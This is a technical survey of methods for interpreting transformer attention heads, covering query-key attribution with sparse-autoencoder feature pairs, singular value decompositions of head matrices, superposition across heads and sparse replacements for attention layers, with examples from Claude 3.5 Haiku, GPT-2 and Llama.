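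## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Even if we know which earlier heads wrote to a position, we may not know which part of the residual vector there made a later head attend to it. Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of sparse-autoencoder features, a method they call query-key attribution.

### Multiplying out the score

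With an autoencoder's feature directions d, its constant vector b and its error e, the two residual vectors are

x_i = Σ_p u_p d_p + b + e_i and x_j = Σ_r v_r d_r + b + e_j.

Here u_p and v_r are the activations of features p and r at the destination and the source. Multiplying out the score gives

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_p Σ_r u_p v_r (d_pᵀ W_QK d_r) + terms that contain b or an error.

Each vector has three kinds of parts, so there are nine kinds of pairings, and the terms from all the pairings add up exactly to the score. If the model normalises the vectors first, the method treats that step as linear for the given text. Kamath and colleagues then sort the terms by size and label each feature with a short description.

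Only the activations and the errors depend on the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls the number in brackets the pair's attention potential. A pair with a large potential still adds nothing to the score unless both features are active.

One of the examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku is a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". Two pairs of features stand out in the scores between the final "Mary" and "Sue". With invented numbers, the terms look like this:

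| Feature at the final "Mary" | Source feature: token after "Mary" | Source feature: name of aunt or uncle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Each row's total is how much the score would fall if we removed that feature from the destination vector. A head of size one could not produce this table, because each entry would be the product of one number for its row and one for its column. With 4 and 3 on the diagonal, the other two entries would have to multiply to 12. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from these mixed pairs, so the head applies at least two separate matching rules. They add that even this is a large simplification, since many other pairs make smaller contributions.

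Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) had earlier tried to reduce the number of pairs during training. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, they trained separate features for queries and keys to reproduce the attention pattern, and then a mask that keeps only the pairs that matter. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists both the strongest pairs and the strongest single features for an open model, Qwen3-1.7B, but for learned attention units rather than the model's own heads.

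### Which heads carried a link

A model has many heads, and explaining a head's scores is useful only if the head matters for the behaviour in question. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to each link in an attribution graph. Take a source feature with activation a_s and direction d_s at position j, and a target feature in the next layer with activation a_t and direction d_t at position i. The loading of head h on the link between them is

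a_s a_t (d_tᵀ W_OV^h d_s) A^h_ij.

The loading is large only if the head attends from i to j and its W_OV turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose a_s = 2 and a_t = 3. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracketed number of 0.1 has a loading of 0.54, while a head with an attention weight of 0.3 and a bracketed number of 0.5 has a loading of 0.9.

The formula assumes that the two features are in adjacent layers. If ten layers of 12 heads lay between them, then in each layer the information could pass through any one of the 12 heads or bypass them all. That gives 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, paths, without counting the choices of intermediate position. Kamath and colleagues avoid tracing these paths by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and measuring links only from one layer to the next. A link can still pass through several heads in parallel,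 but not through several in sequence.

They also tried placing features only on the outputs of attention layers, and replacing these layers with networks of features that move information between positions. Both methods accumulated errors from layer to layer, until the error terms dominated the attributions. The method they chose loses the linear links through MLPs that transcoders provide, so a link through an MLP may hold only for the prompt at hand.

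Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, keep the long links and find a head's share by recalculating the link without the paths through that head. For GPT-2, this takes several hours per graph. They then trained GPT-2 further to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping almost the same loss (a target of 3.50, up from 3.48). Only 0.22% of the connections stayed active, and the calculation took minutes. Over ten graphs, 90% of a link's attribution involved on average 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads, than in the original model. This shows that a model can do the same tasks with much simpler attention, but the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, not the original.

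### "Aunt Sally" and antonyms

An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns could trace the second "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt to the first, but could not explain why a head attended there. Query-key attribution shows that the heads linking the two attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had moved the information that the preceding word was "Aunt" to the position of the first "Sally". This is key-composition, as in the induction heads of two-layer models, except that the later heads match a category as well as a particular token.

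To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the computation of these heads' scores, which left what the heads would copy unchanged. When they removed the features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

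They suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. The loadings on a normal run can therefore miss heads that would take over if the usual ones failed.

The explanation also leaves out position. In a text with several aunts, the token "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but pairing "first name" with "title preceding name" doesn't explain why one title would get more attention than another. Kamath and colleagues leave this to future work.

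In another test, Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large). Weakening the "opposite" features at the destination, again only in the scores, made the model predict "petit" and similar words such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features at the source had a similar but smaller effect. The heads thus need two pieces of information, that the text asks for an opposite and which word to invert.

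Draye and colleagues studied an English version in GPT-2, in which "large" leads to "small". In their sparse model, five heads accounted for 80% of the link, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Their results agree only partly with those for Haiku, although Draye and colleagues describe the two as agreeing. In GPT-2, the features for "opposite" mainly affected the keys, while the queries depended mostly on features for words in quotation marks.

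### Checking answers

For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that carry "B" to the answer attend to "correct answer" features at the source. They do so in any context, but more strongly when features at the destination indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and strengthened them on those of A or C, Haiku's answer changed, which supports this mechanism.

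The explanation of how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct is incomplete. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the year the war ended with features for the end of the war in the question, but error terms hide how information moves between the two.

A yes/no question gave a more surprising result. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answers "No". One would expect the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. They found two groups of heads instead, both of which can attend from the colour to "banana":

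- In concordance heads, pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the score and pairing "red" with "banana" lowers it. When they attend, they activate a feature for plausible properties of things.
- In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. When they attend, they activate a feature for discordant statements.

In both versions of the question, the links started from similar features at "banana", many of them general features of nouns, but the heads that carried the links differed. Head loadings were essential here because a graph without them would have shown roughly the same inputs leading to opposite answers.

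On the "yellow" version, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling just one head's output also changed the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through concordance heads took larger changes than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

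The same concordance heads help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. At "23", some features respond to numbers that are 5 apart. These features raise the heads' attention scores when paired with the "5" in the question and lower them when paired with a "6". Here too, the model doesn't seem to calculate the sum first.

The weights provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of features. The eigenvalues of W_QK itself (not of its symmetric part) tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, as one would expect if concordance heads attend to matches and discordance heads to mismatches.

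### Rhymes and places

Studying one prompt at a time can give a narrow picture of a head. Luger and colleagues therefore built HeadVis, a tool that shows a head's attention over a large sample of text and computes attributions for any pair of tokens. They found that early induction heads in Haiku tend to repeat literally, while middle-layer ones match more loosely, for example between languages or between "aunt" and "uncle".

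One of these heads matches rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", it attends from a later "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair is a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. W_OV copies as it would in an ordinary induction head, mapping a feature for the line break to a feature for predicting one. The only difference is that W_QK matches sounds instead of tokens.

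Attribution also helped explain the head that attends to the one foreign city in a list. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but W_Q and W_K together turn this weak similarity into strong opposition between query and keys (−0.47). Luger and colleagues call this "same-set suppression".

On ordinary text the head is harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. The strongest pair joins an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambia features at "a".

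The pair adds to the score, although the head's queries for countries and its keys for foreign cities have an average similarity close to zero. Both results can hold because the researchers subtracted the average query and the average key before measuring similarity. The head may attend to places in general, except those in the same country.

If that is right, naming Zambia at the destination should reduce the attention. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, cut it to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, clearly higher than for Zambia but much lower than for Ivory Coast, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight. Luger and colleagues also found many examples that don't clearly fit the rule, some of them unrelated to places. They think same-set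 suppression is real but only part of what the head does.

### Matching whole curves

A list of feature pairs can also hide a simpler rule. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the current line's character count with the width of earlier lines. For one prompt, the strongest pair joined a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters with a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. Several such features were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested that they were points on a continuous curve.

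To find the curve, the researchers averaged the residual vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages, which form a twisting curve. Ten features mark points along it, and for most counts two of them are active. When the researchers substituted a different count by changing only the six dimensions, Haiku broke lines in different places.

Line widths form a similar curve, and certain heads align the two curves. The later version of the paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), compares directions for counts with directions for widths. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25, and it is highest when the count equals the width. After one of these heads applies its query and key matrices, the highest similarity is close to 1 and occurs when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends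 to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width.

A two-dimensional version shows how a bilinear score can do this. Place each number t on a circle at u(t) = (cos ωt, sin ωt), and let W_QK turn the width vector back by ε characters. The score between count i and width k is then

u(i)ᵀ W_QK u(k) = cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. If the model instead stored each number as a length along one direction, the score would be a constant times i · k. For a positive constant, this simply grows with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

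A circle is still imprecise. If it covers 200 characters and ε = 5, the score is 1 with 5 characters left and 0.95 with 15 left. More dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so similarity falls faster with distance. This also makes similarity rise again slightly for some numbers further apart, but the softmax mostly suppresses these smaller peaks.

A single head still can't measure the remaining space precisely. One head's output, for example, is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. So the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which separates values that can't be told apart from one head's output.

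Gurnee and colleagues say that features impose a "complexity tax" because they break one rule into many small interactions. For example, ten count features and ten width features would form 100 pairs, while the curve gives a single rule, which is to attend when about ε characters remain. But finding such a curve takes a lot of work and requires knowing which quantity to look for. Here, the feature pairs led the researchers to the curve.

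The simple geometry may also be less common elsewhere. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in how three open models represent four other quantities, such as bracket depth and indentation. They found similar curves when a model can compute the quantity from individual tokens, but more complicated or incoherent representations when it must combine information from several positions. The amount of twisting also differed greatly between models.

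### Starting from a known feature

Lee and colleagues don't use autoencoders and instead test for features that a researcher specifies in advance. Suppose a text puts a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and then asks which box the jam is in. A head could find Z because jam came second in the list, or because the box goes with the word "jam". To isolate the role of order, they proceed as follows:

1. They average the matrix q kᵀ over queries and keys for which the box has the same place in the list as the object in the question.
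2. They average it over queries and keys for which the places differ.
3. They subtract the second average from the first, which cancels whatever doesn't depend on order, and take the main singular directions of the difference.

In toy models with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features. When it didn't, the model packed the features into overlapping dimensions, and the method could no longer separate them. In Llama 3.1 8B, order usually took up two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten. Swapping either component between the keys of the correct box and another box moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect.

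The score then splits into a part for order, a part for the word, and a remainder, which is the part still unexplained. Lee and colleagues point out that where the two sets of dimensions overlap, their shared contribution is attributed to whichever set is removed first.

The split also depends on how the model divides W_QK between its two factors. For example, if q = (1, 0), k = (1, 0) and a feature lies along (1, 1) in the query space, the projection of q onto that direction is (0.5, 0.5), so the feature accounts for 0.5 of the score of 1. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving that of every key leaves all scores the same, but the feature then lies along (2, 1) and accounts for 0.8. Rotary encoding restricts such rescaling but doesn't rule it out. Pairs of residual-stream features avoid the problem because their terms depend only on the product W_QK, not on how it is factored.

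### Limits of explaining one score

An attention weight also depends on the scores of other sources, so explaining one score does not fully explain the weight. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their method provides attributions, including negative ones, for every source. But someone still has to search those attributions by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

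Ranking the terms by size can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose the score of source A has terms of 5 and 2, and the score of source B has terms of 5 and 0. The term of 5 ranks first for A, but it cancels in the softmax because B has it too, so A gets more attention than B only because of the term of 2. One could instead decompose the difference between two scores, or Franco and Crovella's relative attention, into pairs of features, so that terms shared by all the sources drop out.

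Error terms are harder to deal with because they have no description, so a score that depends mainly on them remains unexplained. This stopped Kamath and colleagues in the multiple-choice example, although they had chosen where to place their features partly to keep such errors small.

An attribution also describes one pair of tokens and may not generalise. Haiku's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and a head that also helps track line width attends from the second part to the first. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. The attributions for individual years had suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but each one pairs a feature for "1" with a feature for the particular three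 digits that follow, and the feature for "776" doesn't show how the head treats "987".

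## Splitting one head into simpler parts

The query-key attributions of Kamath and colleagues are only as good as the features that go into them. A head's weights also supply directions of their own, with no autoencoder to train. The singular value decomposition, which Merullo and colleagues applied to W_OV, splits W_QK into

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

The vectors u_k have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and so do the v_k. The singular values σ_k are positive numbers, by convention in order of size, and a head of size 64 has at most 64 of them. The attention score becomes

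x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

Each term is the product of σ_k, the destination vector's component along u_k, and the source vector's component along v_k. Any destination feature can interact with any source feature, but each u_k interacts only with v_k, so the sum has 64 terms instead of thousands. In the small example, the sum has one term, with σ = 2, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1).

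### Why singular directions might match features

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, even a random one, so the singular directions need not mean anything. They may also not match the model's features, because singular directions are always at right angles to each other and features usually aren't.

Suppose a head matches "dog" at the destination with "bark" at the source, and "cat" with "meow", both with strength 1. All four directions have length 1. The "bark" and "meow" directions are orthogonal, while "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The first singular pair then matches "dog" plus "cat" with "bark" plus "meow", with singular value 1.26. The second matches "dog" minus "cat" with "bark" minus "meow", with singular value 0.63. Together the two pairs give the correct scores, but someone who looked only at the first would conclude that the head matches pets with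 noises in general, and would miss that it matches each pet with its own noise.

Franco and colleagues, in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when a head's singular vectors align with feature directions. They added one attention head to a toy autoencoder that has to store 20 features in 10-dimensional vectors, and trained the features and the head together. The autoencoder had to recover which features were active, and the head had to attend from vectors containing a chosen destination feature to vectors containing a chosen source feature.

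Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions. When the head had to match one pair of features, W_QK developed a single large singular value, whose two singular directions lay along the two features. The other features moved to right angles to both. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs, and all 40 features lined up with singular directions. Each pair had a different target strength, which helps because equal singular values leave the singular directions undetermined. In a run that tracked four pairs through training, the pairs lined up one after another, starting with the strongest.

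For a single pair, Franco and colleagues also have a proof. Let x_1 and y_1 be the two features. The columns of X are all the features that can occur at the destination, and the columns of Y are those that can occur at the source. If the target score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, the trained W_QK has rank 1, and its singular directions are proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹ x_1 and (YYᵀ)⁻¹ y_1.

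The inverse corrects for overlap with other features. If the destination features are x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the first formula gives (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to x_2. The head therefore reads a direction that detects x_1 without responding to x_2. This direction differs from x_1 itself, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between them. The two directions coincide exactly when the features are spread evenly in all directions, because XXᵀ is then a multiple of the identity matrix.

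Real features are spread unevenly. Franco and colleagues estimated this unevenness in GPT-2 from sparse-autoencoder directions, then gave the toy model fixed features with similar unevenness. The average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75 even when the unevenness was near the top of the range estimated for GPT-2.

Part of the answer is built into the toy model, since its head only has to match pairs of features. In most runs the head also had at least as many dimensions as pairs to match. When it had fewer, some features had to share directions, though most singular directions still lined up with a feature.

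### A few directions per score

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues indirectly tested whether singular directions match features. If they do, and two tokens contain only a few relevant features, then a few terms of the sum should account for most of the attention. They split relative attention, which is a source's score minus the mean score of the others, into these terms.

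Franco and colleagues used heads that earlier work had linked to indirect object identification. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention, and the number fell during training. The number was also small for most heads in GPT-2 small, across 128 prompts. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values, the attention was no longer concentrated in a few terms. The low rank of W_QK or a few large singular values alone therefore can't explain the concentration.

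The count of one to four somewhat understates how many terms are large. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 5, 4, −4, 1 and −1, the first alone reaches the total of 5, although the next two are nearly as large and cancel each other. The rotation test avoids this problem because its measure takes the size of every term into account. The heads also came from one task, and some did not show the pattern clearly.

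The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values, because each term also depends on how far the two vectors extend along the corresponding direction. A direction with σ = 1 contributes 12 if the vectors extend 3 and 4 along it, while a direction with σ = 10 contributes only 2.5 if they extend 0.5 each. Simplifying an attention head's matrix in the standard way, by keeping only the largest singular values, can therefore remove the terms that determine where the head attends.

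A large singular value can also have no effect because every source extends equally far along v_k. The term is then the same for all sources, and the softmax cancels it. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, therefore rank directions by

σ_k √(a_k b_k),

where a_k is the variance of u_k · x across tokens and b_k is the variance of v_k · x. They used this ranking to find layers in which many directions seem unnecessary, and removed those directions without retraining. Across their models, this cost at most 1.75 points of F1, while cutting the same number of other layers cost up to 50. In Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.58 when they cut the four layers the ranking had picked out, and to 8.11 when they cut four others.

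Their formula misses terms for which all destinations extend equally far along u_k but the sources differ along v_k. In this case a_k is zero, so the importance is zero too, but the term still gives some sources higher scores than others at every destination, as a query bias does. For models with rotary encoding, such as Llama, the decomposition describes only the form at distance zero, which Sanyal and colleagues use as an approximation.

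### Putting names to the directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used a task to determine which directions matter. They attached a number between 0 and 1 to every singular direction in GPT-2 small, including those of the MLPs. They trained these numbers to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible.

On indirect object identification, removing 91% of the directions reduced accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70. On a task about gendered pronouns, removing 97% reduced it only from 0.77 to 0.75. The result was weaker on a task in which the model has to continue with a larger number, where removing 95% of the directions left an exact-match score of 0.33. The selected directions preserved the predictions much better than directions chosen at random or by singular value, which agrees with Franco and colleagues' findings.

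Ahmad and colleagues then examined one head that matters for indirect object identification (head 6 in layer 9):

- The first direction responds more than 20 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to any other.
- The seventh separates names, which average +3.5, from actions such as "went" and "gave", which average −4.4.
- The 28th responds to names, and often more strongly to their first mention. In one sentence "Kevin" scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

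So the direction with the largest singular value seems to concern the start of the text, where attention sinks usually are, rather than the task. Ahmad and colleagues describe the three directions as independent computations. That is plausible for the first, but the other two both pick out names. The token scores alone don't show that the head uses them for different purposes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled the causal role of each direction. Their best causal evidence comes from the pronoun task, where changing the strength of certain directions switched the prediction between "he" and "she" every time.

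*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) automates the naming of directions. It treats a head as a set of channels. Information passes if the destination and the source match a pair of singular directions of W_QK and the source also has a component along a direction that W_OV reads. For every head in Llama 3.2-1B, a language model labelled the top three directions of each kind, using texts that activate them.

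In head 25 of layer 11, the second query direction has a label about festivals, and the paired key direction has one about months and holidays. Two of the directions that W_OV reads concern Christmas and Halloween. When a text mentions Halloween and later a pumpkin, the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", presumably to mark the pumpkin as a Halloween pumpkin and not a vegetable. This attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the second singular value to zero. The head's first pair of directions has an unrelated label, about places of origin.

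The researchers scored each label by how well it predicts which texts activate the direction. The festival labels had F1 scores of 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random guessing, but many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suspect that those directions have more abstract functions. They also warn that a high score doesn't prove a direction is meaningful, because earlier work obtained plausible labels even for random features. Experiments like the one with the pumpkin are better evidence, though they cover only a few heads. The researchers also labelled only the directions with the largest singular values, so they may have left out many that matter on a given text.

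The same approach works on the output side. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, decomposed W_OV in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP represents images and captions in one shared space, so they could compare each singular direction with text directly. They wrote each direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts, which include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds" for one direction, and "late december" and "winterwear" for another.

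Gentile and colleagues' method favours concepts that resemble the ones already on the list, so the method itself produces some of this neatness. Their edits are more convincing, because changing individual singular values made the model less sensitive to misleading cues and to unsafe content without any retraining.

### Directions from contrasting examples

The contrastive method of Lee and colleagues also ends in a singular value decomposition, but it decomposes the difference between two averages of q kᵀ instead of W_QK. The resulting directions therefore describe something the researcher has chosen to study, such as how a head represents order. Lee and colleagues measure how many dimensions this representation needs by counting the singular values that account for 99% of the difference's squared Frobenius norm.

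Lee and colleagues found that order took up two or three dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and word identity nine or ten. They also studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, for example all the fruits. Each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up one dimension.

The result for categories is less informative than it looks. The queries in the fruit sample are all for fruits, so they are probably almost identical. If q is the same vector every time, the difference is q times a row vector, which has rank 1 whatever the keys are. The result for order doesn't have this problem, because its queries refer to different places in the list.

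These numbers also aren't directly comparable with the one to four terms that Franco and colleagues found. Those terms explain the attention between two particular tokens, while Lee and colleagues count the dimensions a head needs across thousands of prompts.

To test the category directions, they swapped the keys' components along them between an item of the requested category and an item of another. This moved much of the attention to the wrong item, far more than swapping five random dimensions did, but some stayed. In their toy models, swapping all the known features had moved all the attention. The heads in Llama must therefore also use something else, which the method can't find unless someone first guesses what it is.

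A researcher may also define a feature too coarsely. In the toy models, the head represented each part of a feature separately when the parts varied independently and the head had enough dimensions.

### Heads with several jobs

A head that follows several matching rules may do several unrelated jobs, or the rules may all serve one job. Luger and colleagues found an apparent example of each in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

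The first is an early head that helps track line width, whose attention from "776" to "1" in the year 1776 turned out to work only for years from 1000 to 1986. On ordinary text it has three jobs:

- It attends from a line break to the previous line break.
- It attends from the last three digits of a year to the first.
- It attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

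These jobs account for most of the examples in which the head is active. The researchers also collected the head's queries, keys and outputs and plotted them along the directions in which they vary most. All three plots showed a separate cluster for each job, which agrees with the attention patterns. Such plots can mislead because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the score, and Luger and colleagues use them only to suggest hypotheses.

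The second is the head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question, although none of the examples that activate it most are multiple-choice questions. In one it helps to classify the sentiment of a text, and in another it follows a dialogue between two speakers. In every case, W_OV copies what is stored at the source, and the scores seem to match content that the model has marked as relevant with a destination where it is about to produce such content.

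The features differ in each setting, and the plots show one continuous cloud. To see whether the head treats these features alike, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the key matrix and looked for other features that end up close to it. They found features that mark other kinds of relevant content. These features are almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. For the line-width head, a feature for years ended up close only to other features for years.

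Luger and colleagues therefore think that the answer-selection head does one job, but they aren't sure. They have looked at only a few examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to predict what the head will do on a new text. If they are right, a list of singular directions or feature pairs would split that single job into parts that should be kept together.

### Jobs spread over several heads

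A single head may also be too small a unit. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has units by assigning each feature a combination of units. In attention, this would mean that several heads perform one function together while each also contributes to other functions. Suppose one head writes d + e and another writes d − e whenever both attend to a certain token. Each output is a mixture of d and e, but the two add up to 2d.

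This differs from one head having several jobs. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head of size 64 can write the output of each job in a different direction, so later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined which case applies to the line-width head.

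The evidence for superposition across heads is indirect. Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with sparse features that move between positions. A feature has an activation a_j at each source and arrives at destination i with the strength

Σ_j (Σ_h c_h A^h_ij) a_j.

The A^h_ij are the original model's attention weights, and each feature has learned coefficients c_h that weight the heads' patterns. When Jermyn and colleagues allowed each feature to use only one head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection.

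There were also signs of sharing across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers at once needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same combined error.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small units and calculated how much each original head contributes to each unit. The share of units spread over several heads is about 25% in the main text but about half in the more detailed appendix, where a unit counts as belonging to a single head if that head supplies more than 90% of it.

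Still, as of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. An example would be a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear across several. The heads that track line width and position as a group don't qualify, because each makes sense on its own. He and colleagues describe a unit that predicts a repeated "you", but it doesn't qualify either, because the two heads that contribute to it about equally are both ordinary induction heads. Redundancy between heads that do the same thing could by itself account for some of the spread that both studies measured.

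### Three replacements for an attention layer

Researchers would like to replace a whole attention layer with units that each do one thing, as transcoders do for MLPs. The three main methods all learn thousands of units, of which only a few are active at a time, and each unit writes along a single direction. They differ in where the attention patterns come from:

| Method | Attention pattern | What it shows about a unit |
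|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the layer's output | The original model's, already applied | Where the unit is active at the destination |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns for each unit | Which source the information comes from |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New patterns from newly learned queries and keys | Which features make the unit attend there |

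The sparse autoencoder is the easiest to train because it needs only one position at a time. Direct feature attribution can trace a feature back to its sources, but the heads that supply it vary from text to text. Jermyn and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs and found them only moderately useful, because one could often guess them from the rest of the graph.

Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multi-token transcoders, which assign fixed heads to each feature. One of their features attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The transcoder reuses the original attention patterns, so it can't explain how they arise.

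In low-rank sparse attention, the method of He and colleagues, each unit computes its own scores and keeps the softmax, so one can split a unit's score into pairs of features. Neuronpedia offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which these units replace the attention layers and transcoders replace the MLPs.

He and colleagues found that three units in Llama-3.1-8B carry information about the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In automatic tests on Pythia-160M, units from low-rank sparse attention were about as easy to interpret as sparse-autoencoder features. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the rest.

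The attention scores are no simpler than before. He and colleagues wanted each unit to have a rank-1 query-key matrix, but the error rose sharply when they used fewer dimensions than the original heads have. They kept all 64 dimensions in Pythia-160M and saved parameters by letting 64 units share one set of queries and keys. Such a group is almost an ordinary head in which only some output directions are active at a time, so it isn't clear that its units can be interpreted independently. Learning new queries and keys reduced the unexplained share of the output's variance only slightly, from 12.4% with the original ones to 11.3%.

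The softmax may be one reason why rank-1 scores fail. In the earlier example of a source with two possible matches, one head with both rules gives the source a weight of 0.17 for one match and 0.80 for two. With two matches, two heads with one rule each give it 0.17 apiece, or 0.34 in total. Multiplying both heads' outputs by 2.4 would correct this case, but a single match would then count as 0.40 instead of 0.17. The singular value decomposition splits a score exactly, but giving each part its own head doesn't produce outputs that add up to the original head's output.

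Rank-1 outputs have a different drawback. A head that copies any token has to write in many directions, so all three methods split it into many units. He and colleagues list separate induction units for "ve", last names and abbreviations, although the original heads may apply a single rule to all of them. Jermyn and colleagues often saw several induction features with almost identical head mixtures, which suggests they are fragments of one behaviour. When they grouped features by these mixtures, the groups came in all sizes, with no gap between behaviours that move one direction and those that move many. There may therefore be no single number of output directions that suits every unit.

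An earlier attempt by Jermyn and colleagues let the training choose. They replaced a layer with many full heads and penalised each head by

(sum of singular values of W_QK × sum of singular values of W_OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1.

With β = 0.75 and all singular values equal to 1, one head that implements two unrelated skip-trigrams has a penalty of (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.8, while two heads with one each have a total penalty of 2, so splitting lowers the penalty. An induction head with ten matching directions and ten output directions has a penalty of (10 × 10)^0.75 = 31.6. Splitting its output over ten heads, each of which needs all ten matching directions, would raise the total to 56.2. A definition of a single job should give both results. Some heads in the replacement layer were interpretable, but the training never worked well enough, and Jermyn and colleagues moved on to simpler experiments.

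Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a single head. For the line-width head, this would mean looking for three heads that each do one of its jobs and checking that together they reproduce its output.

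## Attention layers without the softmax

Some language models have no softmax in their attention layers, and comparing them with ordinary models shows how much of a head's behaviour depends on it. In the simplest version, a head uses each attention score directly as the weight:

output at i = Σ_j (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j) W_OV x_j.

Researchers call this linear attention because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for softmax attention grows with the square of the length. The head's output is a cubic polynomial in its inputs, not a linear function, because each term contains the destination vector once and the source vector twice. Doubling every residual vector therefore multiplies the output by eight.

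Since the query is the same for every source, it can move outside the sum:

Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j = S_i q_i, where S_i = Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ.

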